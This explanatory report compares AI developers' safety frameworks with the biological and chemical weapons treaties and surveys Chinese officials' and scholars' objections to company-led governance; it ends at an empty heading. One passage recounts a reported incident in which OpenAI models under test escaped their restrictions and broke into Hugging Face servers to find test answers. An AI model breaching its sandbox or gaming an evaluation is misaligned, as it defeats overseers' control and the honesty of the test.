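# Chinese objections to company-led safety frameworks as a basis for governing weapons of mass destruction

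## Company safety frameworks and weapons treaties

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and the steps it will take if a model has them. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, issued its first one in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its own. Both companies worry about models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, meaning biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. (OpenAI's framework also covers cyber attack, which is a separate category.)

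States have dealt with these weapons for much longer than AI companies have, mostly through treaties. The two that bear most directly on current AI models are the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, because developers have written their most detailed thresholds for biology and chemistry. Chinese officials and scholars hold that states should also make the rules for AI and weapons, mainly through the United Nations, and they object to basing governance on frameworks that companies wrote for themselves.

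### How a safety framework works

The safety frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI have roughly five steps: name a danger, set a capability threshold, test the model against that threshold, add safeguards, and decide whether to release the model.

Naming a danger means saying who might do what with a model's help. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes someone with minimal expertise who recreates a known biological threat and a highly skilled person who creates a weapon. OpenAI adds that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. Because a model supplies knowledge and troubleshooting but not a pathogen, the danger depends on how much of the difficulty came from a lack of knowledge.

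Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, sets two capability thresholds, or levels of ability that cause concern, for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic supposes there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists.

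Developers try to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone trying to make a weapon, beyond what they could get without it. A model gives no uplift by repeating a library textbook, but it might give a good deal by working out why an experiment failed. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's lower threshold as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

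That date keeps the baseline fixed. If testers instead compared each new model with everything online at the time, including rival chatbots, each would add only a little to the last, and perhaps none would ever cross the threshold, however large the total increase became. For its higher threshold, Anthropic similarly suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Next the developer tests the model, with its own staff and sometimes with outsiders. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and a determined user may be able to get more. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one. The company thought the tests were unlikely to have badly underestimated the models. In October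 2024 it also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which it said could miss new risks, and began to require an argued case that a model was far enough from a threshold. This is probably a better way to find out what a model can do, but it leaves more to the company's own judgment.

If a model crosses the lower threshold, or comes too close for the company to rule it out, safeguards follow. Anthropic's plan from 2024 had four layers:

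- Access controls, which set how strict the protections are for different users, so that a vetted laboratory can get an exemption.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models that read a user's request and the answer as it appears, and can cut the answer off.
- Slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's restrictions.

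Anthropic also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of the four layers.

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI estimates how likely a model is to cause severe harm once it is in use with its safeguards in place. The same model might pose little risk behind good filters but a serious risk if anyone could download it. This is model-level risk, which depends on what a particular model can do and how its developer releases and guards it, not on AI in general.

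The last step is the decision to release, and Anthropic's rule for it has changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a clear if-then form. The company could release a model that was far enough below the threshold, or one that had passed it if the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were enough.

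In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. For the lower weapons threshold, the company still expects to meet the standard it recommends but does not guarantee it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", an employee, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. The board and a body of trustees learn of the decision afterwards, and their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

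At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at its "High" threshold until it judges that the risks are sufficiently minimized. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so its text may change.

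### How a weapons treaty works

Governments negotiate a treaty, and it binds only the states that choose to join. The BWC, a short text of 15 articles, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 member states. Members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and never to help anyone else get them. A member can leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

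These treaties bind governments and depend on national law to reach companies and individuals. Article IV of the BWC requires each member to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. The CWC is more specific. Its Article VII requires members to criminalise everything the convention forbids states to do. National courts can then try individuals and corporations, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that runs the CWC, explains in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

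Some treaties add verification, meaning checks by outsiders that a state or company is keeping a commitment. The CWC, which has a good deal of it, lists certain chemicals in three "Schedules" and requires members to declare what their industries do with them. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, companies, universities and public bodies send their data to the government, which passes a declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of each year. The government must also declare planned activity for Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled group, at least 90 days before the year begins.

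OPCW inspectors then visit plants to check whether the declarations are complete and accurate. These routine visits are cooperative, and the inspectors do not look for hidden programs. The CWC provides for challenge inspections to find such programs. Any member can request one at very short notice anywhere on another member's territory, at declared or undeclared sites, and the other state may not refuse.

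The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no independent inspection body, a gap that Prior (2026) calls fatal in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. A member that suspects another of cheating can request consultations or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include China and the United States, can veto a resolution to investigate. Members are still negotiating over compliance and verification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

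Part of the difference is physical. A chemical arsenal requires large amounts of material and a large plant, and the CWC's definition of a weapons production facility excludes sites that can make less than a tonne a year. Quantity is a much less reliable sign of a biological weapons program because microbes multiply, so a small vial can grow into a large stock. Much of the equipment that would grow a weapon also grows vaccines.

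### A ban defined by purpose

Neither treaty limits its ban to a fixed list of substances. Article II of the CWC defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The definition covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". The ban extends well beyond the chemicals in the treaty's Schedules, which only determine what members must declare. Chlorine is on none of the Schedules and industry uses it worldwide, but anyone who releases it to kill people has used a chemical weapon.

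Similarly, Article I of the BWC covers biological agents and toxins of any origin, however made, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification.

If an AI model designed a poison or pathogen that had never existed, possessing it for hostile use would already be illegal under the two treaties as written. Both sides in this dispute agree that such weapons should be illegal, but they disagree about who should act earlier, while someone is still discussing the weapon with a model.

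### The gap between them

Suppose a science graduate in one country asks a model built in another for help in growing a dangerous pathogen. If the graduate's own state has done what Article IV requires, making the weapon is a crime there. A government that helped the graduate would violate Article III. But neither treaty mentions AI models, sets rules for the developer whose model gave the advice, or requires anyone to test a model before release. A government could fairly read "necessary measures" in Article IV as covering AI developers, but each government makes that choice for itself. OPCW inspectors check chemicals and chemical plants, not AI models. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organization's scientific advisers, shows that the organization is considering the subject, but the advisers' work does not bind states or companies.

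A safety framework applies where the treaties have no provisions. A classifier may cut off the graduate's conversation before the model gives any useful help. But Anthropic's policy covers only Anthropic's models, so the graduate can try a developer with weaker rules or none, or download a model whose weights are public. A developer can also change its own policy. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and issued nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026.

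Some governments have begun to pass laws that fall between voluntary company frameworks and international treaties. According to GovAI, the company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice. Such laws give some legal force to what began as voluntary promises, but only in the places that pass them. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, with different countries harmonizing their rules.

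Critics in China and elsewhere raise three objections to relying on the frameworks. The accountability objection is that companies write, judge and change their own rules, and no one can hold them to account. The legitimacy objection is that private companies have no mandate to decide security matters for other countries. The universality objection is that company rules bind only a few developers and leave most states without a voice.

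Defenders of the frameworks reply that treaties are too slow, because states need years to agree on a text while developers release new models every few months. They also argue that treaties are too general, because a ban on a whole class of weapons cannot specify which safeguards a particular model needs before release.

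## What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials have made many statements about governing AI since 2023, and some carry far more authority than others. A speech by Xi Jinping, who leads both the state and the Communist Party, sets wording that officials below him repeat. A white paper states the central government's position. A foreign ministry spokesman's answer is also official, but it covers only what a reporter asked. Essays in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, show which arguments the leadership is willing to see in print, but they don't bind the government. Standards bodies have the least political authority, but they write the guidance that companies in China use.

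In an answer on September 15, 2026, a spokesman said directly that companies can't solve the problem by themselves, which no official does elsewhere in the main texts. By then, officials had been discussing companies, the UN and weapons for three years, mostly separately.

### Principles and plans, 2023 to 2025

The first major text was the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi Jinping announced at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. It is a short list of principles with no means of enforcing them.

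The ministry welcomes companies, alongside governments and international organizations, as participants in governing AI. It says developers should make their models easier to explain and predict, keep them under human control, and build them so that others can review, monitor and trace them. It also wants a system of tests graded by risk, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI do when they test a model against a capability threshold. It does not say who would run the tests or judge the results.

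The ministry supports discussions at the UN about a new international institution to govern AI. It is vaguer about weapons. It warns against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals, and asks major countries to be prudent with military AI, but it never names biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. China's ambassador sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General, and the heading of the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists the BWC among the relevant agenda items. Someone evidently saw a connection with the treaty, but the Initiative doesn't explain it.

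Other senior officials spoke in similar terms. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit that wants international limits on advanced AI, collects several examples. Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang offered to work with all countries, under the UN, on "robust rules" for AI. MIRI chose these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are a poor guide to Chinese officials' objections.

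The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. Point 11 of its 13 points calls for taking the UN as the "main channel." That point concerns digital governance in general and puts most of its emphasis on helping developing countries catch up. It also supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

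The same plan gives companies a considerable role. Point 8 emphasizes industry's part in writing technical standards, including security standards, and point 13 encourages AI companies from different countries to cooperate on safety in particular fields. The ministry also calls for a system to test and evaluate risks, shared information about threats, and platforms on which countries would recognize one another's safety assessments. The plan does not mention weapons. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization on the same day, according to *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) in the state-run Global Times. The organization came into being a year later.

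Neither document seems to attack companies that test their own models. The ministry seems to have pictured companies supplying much of the technical practice while states agreed on the rules, but this is an inference, because it never sets out that division of labor.

### The arms control white paper

China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on November 27, 2025. China had published two earlier white papers on arms control, in 1995 and 2005. The new one is the first with a full chapter on "emerging fields" such as outer space, cyberspace and AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*.

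AI comes up mainly in two places. The new chapter covers its military uses, where the office wants people to keep control of weapons systems. In the section on chemical weapons, a single clause calls the security concerns raised by the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both peaceful and hostile uses) "increasingly prominent". The biosecurity section warns that people may misuse new biotechnologies but does not mention AI.

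In its newsletter AI Safety in China, the Beijing-based group Concordia AI describes this as what it thinks is the first central government policy document to link AI explicitly with dual-use chemicals. The group suggests that the document may mention chemical risks but not biological or nuclear ones because its drafters wanted to publicize a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the OPCW. It adds that Chinese government bodies have raised AI-related biological and nuclear risks elsewhere, so the omission probably doesn't mean that Beijing is unaware of them.

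The office is much more definite about rule-making. It writes that exclusive rules, standards and codes of conduct drawn up by "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that all states accept. It agrees with the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, that universal agreements negotiated by many states are the best way to deal with proliferation. It also rejects attempts to replace the UN as a platform.

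These passages are the closest official doctrine comes to the legitimacy and universality objections. The office was complaining about other states, above all one it calls "a certain country", which withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and can only be the United States. It did not apply the argument to companies, but a reader could infer that if a group of elected governments has no right to set security rules for the rest of the world, a company in San Francisco presumably has even less.

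The white paper presents companies as bodies that the state supervises. The government trains them to comply with export controls, for instance, and lets foreign inspectors into chemical plants. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 OPCW inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and the office says no other CWC member has received more. China wants a similar arrangement for biology, through a legally binding protocol to the BWC with effective verification. So the Chinese government's view is that states should negotiate weapons treaties, which should then cover industry. The white paper doesn't apply this approach to AI developers.

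The office also notes that scientific and technological progress has made the risk of non-state actors acquiring weapons of mass destruction more complicated. This bears indirectly on the company frameworks, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are mostly about that risk. The office's remedies are export controls and a 2004 Security Council resolution that requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. Both mainly concern goods, technology and the conduct of states, so they would largely not cover a chatbot's advice to someone who already has a laboratory.

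### July 2026

The following summer Xi took up AI governance himself in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. He said AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation, not a "solo performance by a single country". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control, and for a global framework based on consensus "at an early date". He also opposed putting one country's security above that of others.

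Xi's speech, the most authoritative of the texts, mentions businesses as beneficiaries of AI but says nothing about company safety rules or weapons. In both the Chinese and English texts, Xi refers to the UN's "important role", a slightly weaker phrase than the usual "main channel". He asks countries to put that role into effect in the Chinese text, but only to recognize it in the English. This wording shouldn't be given much weight, since diplomats used "main channel" both before and after the speech. Still, the strongest claim for the UN comes from the foreign ministry's texts, not from Xi's speech.

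A week later *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary under the name Zhong Yan on an accident at the American company OpenAI. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Researchers had lowered the safety restrictions to find the models' limits but had not given them direct internet access. The models reached the internet anyway and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently looking for material about the test. Zhong (2026) compares them to an examinee who climbs out of the exam room and goes through the teacher's drawers for the answers.

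Zhong blames US policy, arguing that the United States lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety. According to Zhong, this makes it very likely that AI will get out of control, and the break-in is an example. Zhong also criticizes the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. Zhong still sees a role for companies in safety, and asks the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology cautiously, fit their models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely.

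Asking this suggests that Zhong considers company safeguards necessary and faults the American government for not demanding enough of them. The commentary has limited weight because it is a signed piece on the journal's website, and the accident was a cyber attack, which is a different danger from weapons of mass destruction. Still, it shows that someone can blame American self-regulation and also want better safeguards inside American companies.

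### September 12 to 15, 2026

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he warned that large groups of AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months to a year if developers did not agree to hold back. He wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

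The Global Times responded on Sunday with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Asked about the essay on Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. As ABC News reported them, neither response addressed Anthropic's rules for its own models. The dispute at this stage was about chips and containment. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

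The same Monday, a Chinese standards committee known as TC260 released new guidance on AI safety, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The timing probably had nothing to do with Amodei, since this was the third edition in three years and came out at the opening ceremony of a national cybersecurity week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The committee wrote the framework for a whole country's industry, unlike the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI have. The national internet regulator guided the work, and research institutes and companies helped. In the preface, the committee dwells on automated cyber attacks and on signs that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement.

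*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the committee China's most influential AI standards body. Its guidance is not law. In an interview on state television (CCTV News, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described the guidance as a yardstick regulators can use to judge a company. Wen expected companies to follow it partly for that reason and partly because customers would trust them more.

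CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) says that under the framework, the government supervises and companies carry the main responsibility, while industry bodies, the public and international cooperation supplement their work. Companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Li Yangchun, of a state institute that helped write the guidance, told the broadcaster that third-party verification and regulators' reviews and spot checks accompany companies' own assessments.

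China's own design includes self-assessment, but with outside checks that distinguish it from Anthropic's policy, under which the chief executive and another employee decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. It is less clear how far those checks exist in practice. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical center, told CCTV News that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed.

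On Tuesday, September 15, a reporter returned to the subject at the foreign ministry's daily briefing. According to *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (Shao and Wu, 2026), the reporter asked whether the ministry could say more about the American executives' calls for a slowdown, and how China assessed the risk that AI might help someone make biological weapons.

In the answer Shao and Wu report, Guo did not mention biological weapons. After noting the Americans' remarks, Guo repeated, almost word for word, a passage from Xi's July speech about keeping AI pointed towards good and refining measures against loss of control. Guo said that China takes AI's risks seriously and works to prevent abuse and malicious use, and gave the previous day's guidance as an example. Guo then argued for multilateralism, again largely in Xi's words, but added one sentence that was not in the speech, saying that it is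 hard to arrive at effective solutions by relying only on individual countries or companies. The answer ended with China's support for the UN as the main channel.

The official English version differs in meaning from the Chinese. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo says that "no single country or enterprise" can develop effective solutions on its own. The Chinese is softer, using "hard to" rather than "cannot", but it may also be more pointed. Its expression for "individual countries" (*gebie guojia*) often means "certain countries" in Chinese political writing, with the United States in mind, and the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 uses it for countries that impose export controls and bypass the UN. A Chinese reader could see a complaint about particular countries and companies where an English reader sees a general remark that nobody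 can do this alone. In both versions, Guo says that efforts by individual countries or companies are not enough, not that they are useless or improper.

The English report also shortens the reporter's question to how China assesses "the risks posed by AI". It leaves out biological weapons, so anyone who read only the English would not know that the subject had come up.

The connection to AI-made biological weapons comes from the reporter's question. Guo's sentence about countries and companies concerns AI governance in general, and the answer would have fitted almost any question about AI risk. Guo may well have meant that China rejects company rules as a way of preventing such weapons, but the answer doesn't establish this. Spokesmen often work from prepared lines, and Guo had reason to be bland because Xi and Donald Trump were due to discuss AI governance on September 24.

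That sentence also mentions countries before companies. Guo was criticizing governments that act alone at least as much as firms that do. An American law requiring every developer to test for biological risk would address some complaints about companies regulating themselves, but it would still come from a single country. By the same reasoning, the guidance Guo had just cited cannot be enough either, because one country wrote it and it gives companies the main responsibility. Guo didn't dwell on that, though it is consistent with wanting a global framework on top of national ones.

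### At the Security Council and in *Qiushi*

Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports a speech by Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on September 23. Fu again supported the UN as the main channel and asked for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice. Fu also said that AI is the common property of mankind and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. This is the closest anyone in these texts comes to complaining about private power, but Fu named no company and mainly objected to states that form exclusive circles and force others to choose sides.

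Fu again named terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs as people who might misuse AI, and called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to stop them. He also discussed AI in warfare. Xinhua did not report any mention of weapons of mass destruction, although the Council would be a natural place to raise them. Two months later, Fu made much the same case to the Council about new technologies in general. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he called for support for the UN as the main channel of global technology governance and opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty.

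Qing (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), gives the frankest account of what the UN can manage. It appeared in issue 22 of the Party journal *Qiushi* on November 16. The essay makes the usual case against the United States without naming it, accusing "individual countries" of imposing repeated export controls and bypassing the UN to form clubs. According to World Bank figures it cites, a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 86% of AI startups, while most developing countries have little part in AI and little say over its rules. The essay uses these figures to make the universality objection, although the unfairness it describes is between countries.

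Qing then concedes that negotiating a single global technical standard or rule often takes years, while AI changes quickly and its risks tend to spread widely before anyone catches up with them. In Qing's view, the UN has more authority and represents more countries than any other forum, but it has difficulty coordinating the others because of "multiple complex factors". Even where countries agree on principles, they often talk for a long time without deciding anything.

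Qing and Western defenders of company frameworks largely agree that multilateral talks are slow. But Qing attributes part of the delay to rivalry between the great powers and to governments that avoid the UN, and argues that going around the UN again would make matters worse. The essay recommends better technical tools for spotting and assessing risks, flexible arrangements that respect each country's own choice of rules, and cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services for ordinary people.

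AI and weapons of mass destruction must be one of the most sensitive subjects, so countries that took up subjects in Qing's order would probably reach it late. Public health monitoring might help catch an outbreak early, but it wouldn't stop a model from helping to cause one. The essay doesn't resolve this problem. It warns that AI might one day threaten human survival, and discusses forged recordings, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

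Qing writes in closing, much as Guo did, that global AI governance cannot be achieved at one stroke by relying on a single country or a single mechanism. Qing uses "mechanism" where Guo used "companies", and the UN is presumably a mechanism too. The phrase "main channel" had always implied that there were other channels. Qing lists industry alliances, along with the UN, regional organizations and summits, among the places where people are now working on the rules, and complains that nobody coordinates them.

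### How much of the objection is on the record

Chinese officials give companies a role in AI safety. The 2023 Initiative gives developers safety duties, the Action Plan encourages companies to cooperate on safety, and the 2026 guidance makes them mainly responsible for it. Guo objected to relying on companies alone. That objection and officials' repeated support for the UN imply fairly directly that they would not accept a company's own policy as the basis of global governance. But none of them says so about Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy by name, or discusses whether a particular capability threshold is set at the right level.

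Officials have been much clearer about some of the three objections than others. They have often and plainly objected on grounds of universality, usually by demanding that developing countries have more say. The legitimacy objection is mostly an inference from the white paper, which is aimed at blocs of states. Guo said that individual countries and companies are unlikely to find *effective* solutions, which is an objection about results rather than legitimacy. A company could try to answer it with evidence that its safeguards work, but that evidence wouldn't address a complaint about its mandate.

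The best evidence on accountability is how China treats companies at home. Regulators there are supposed to check companies' self-assessments, which suggests that they don't think self-assessment is enough. Officials do not use this as an argument against American companies in any of these texts, though it would probably be their strongest, since it doesn't depend on who writes the international rules.

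Official texts support treaties against weapons of mass destruction and UN-centered governance of AI, but they hardly ever connect the two. The white paper's clause on chemicals is the main exception, and it proposes no rule for AI models. Experts have gone further. AI Safety in China describes a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organizes. In it, around 40 Chinese and foreign contributors proposed joint restrictions on using AI in sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and missile work, within a UN-centered system. The official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

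## The arguments of Chinese scholars

Scholars have more freedom than officials to explain what might be wrong with company rules, and several at Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities have written about the power of AI companies. Few of them discuss safety frameworks, and the two works that discuss the frameworks at greatest length approve of them. The critics write instead about "a few countries and leading enterprises" or about exclusive groups of states, and seldom mention biological or chemical weapons.

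None of these scholars fully develops the accountability, legitimacy or universality objection to safety frameworks. They supply premises, mostly in articles and interviews about AI governance in general, and the reader usually has to draw the conclusion about safety frameworks.

### Who names the frameworks

Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives the longest list of company frameworks in *分布式 AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance", 2025). She includes those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and counts them as progress. She describes their common core as a rule that a developer must not rashly deploy a model that has reached a dangerous threshold unless it has adequate safeguards. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) go further and want China to make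 such frameworks compulsory. They work at Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan, as well as at Williams College in the United States and at Oxford.

Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance has named Anthropic in commentaries on its chief executive's policy proposals and on its call for a pause in AI research. The center's main annual report, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), by Yao Xu and a team, is more general. Yao complains that a few countries and leading enterprises keep concentrating their advantages in computing power, data, models and standard-setting.

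"Small circles", another common phrase, usually refers to groups of countries. *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程* (Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, 2026), an article on the UN as the main channel for global AI governance, describes them as exclusive groups that some countries form along ideological lines. Both Jiangs work at Fudan and belong to Yao's team, so the Fudan texts shouldn't count as independent sources.

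Other writers discuss companies in other contexts. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), a September 2026 essay for a Beijing reading society, treats Anthropic and OpenAI mainly as competitors of Chinese firms. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal *战略决策研究* on commercial actors' role in the militarization of AI.

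Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji reviewed earlier research on the UN and AI, including a 2025 article by Zhang Linghan on rule-making, and found no systematic account of how the UN deals with the other bodies that govern AI. Scholars who want the UN to replace or supervise company frameworks would need such an account.

This section covers a small group of authors in a large literature. Other prominent writers on AI governance, such as Ji Weidong, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, may well have been more direct.

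### The accountability objection

Much of the material for this objection comes from an interview with three scholars that *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published in 2026. *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, from Tracking People's Daily, includes the interview in Chinese and English.

Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's school of international studies, worries that decision-makers increasingly rely on company-owned AI. The companies control the main models and huge amounts of user data. Tang adds that they develop AI in a competition that mostly lacks order and rules. Song Guoyou of Fudan University points out that large AI companies help govern AI but also need to be governed themselves. According to Song, they want profit and market leadership, so they are skeptical of a government-led system and resist it.

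Jiang Xiaojuan adds that a safety problem may stay hidden for a long time because only developers really know how their algorithms work, and even regulators and outside engineers struggle to understand them.

Put together, these points make an argument:

1. A rule that a company writes and judges for itself is dependable only if outsiders can detect a breach and make the company pay for it.
2. Outsiders have trouble detecting breaches, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does.
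3. Companies have reasons to loosen their rules, because they want profit and a lead over their rivals.
4. So a company's own safety framework is not a dependable constraint once safety becomes expensive.

Jiang makes the point about information and Song makes the point about motives, but neither draws the conclusion. Jiang in fact argues that outsiders can penalize companies, because an AI company needs enormous numbers of users and must keep their trust.

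Jiang's best example is Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent. In early 2025 Tencent introduced terms that gave it permanent, irrevocable rights to whatever users uploaded or generated. Users were furious, and Tencent revised the terms three times between March 1 and March 5 and finally apologized. The government said nothing during this time, and Jiang suggests it may not have had time to understand the matter.

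This probably wouldn't work for weapons. Anyone can read a user agreement, but customers can't tell whether a company properly tested whether its model helps with pathogens. Most of the people a mistake would harm aren't customers. A bad copyright clause annoys many users at once, so the company hears about it early, whereas a weapons safeguard might fail only once and without warning.

Jiang contrasts AI with nuclear non-proliferation, which concerns the military conduct of governments and has little to do with markets or daily life. A chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen does not fit this contrast well. It is a consumer product, so reputation matters to the company that sells it, but it could cause the kind of harm that non-proliferation rules exist to prevent.

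Jiang also admits that voluntary governance has no power to punish. Jiang writes that voluntary arrangements can't work effectively when an issue has a "military" or "national" character, and that states and intergovernmental organizations are then indispensable. Jiang doesn't say whether a private person's misuse of a chatbot to make a weapon belongs in that category. If it does, the most favorable Chinese account of company frameworks implies that they can't work effectively against the risk that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds address.

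For ordinary misuse, Jiang would rather punish offenders severely than restrict the technology, reasoning that knives and cars can kill, but banning them would sacrifice too much. This argument is much weaker for a weapon that might kill thousands of people before anyone finds out who made it. Jiang does want stricter prevention in high-risk fields, naming the military and finance.

Anthropic's revision of its policy gives the objection some support. Jiang cited version 2.2, which fitted the description of a common core fairly well. Four months after Jiang's article came out, Anthropic replaced that version with one that guarantees less, the February 2026 policy that GovAI analyzes. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but it didn't need outside approval to make it.

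A cruder version of the objection concerns motives. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to the timing of Anthropic's June 4 call for the main AI laboratories to slow down or pause. Days earlier, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing is a reason to check what Anthropic says about risk, but it isn't evidence that its safeguards fail, because whether a filter blocks dangerous answers doesn't depend on why the company built it.

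Even at its strongest, the accountability argument doesn't favor the UN in particular. A national inspector with access to the models, or an independent auditor free to publish, would also remove the problem of companies judging themselves. Jiang proposes requiring companies to let outsiders question how their algorithms handle public content, and to give authorized public bodies or selected researchers access to data. Yao warns that as governments, firms, researchers and civil society come to share authority over AI, it becomes harder to say who is accountable. An international arrangement with many participants could have the same problem.

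### The legitimacy objection

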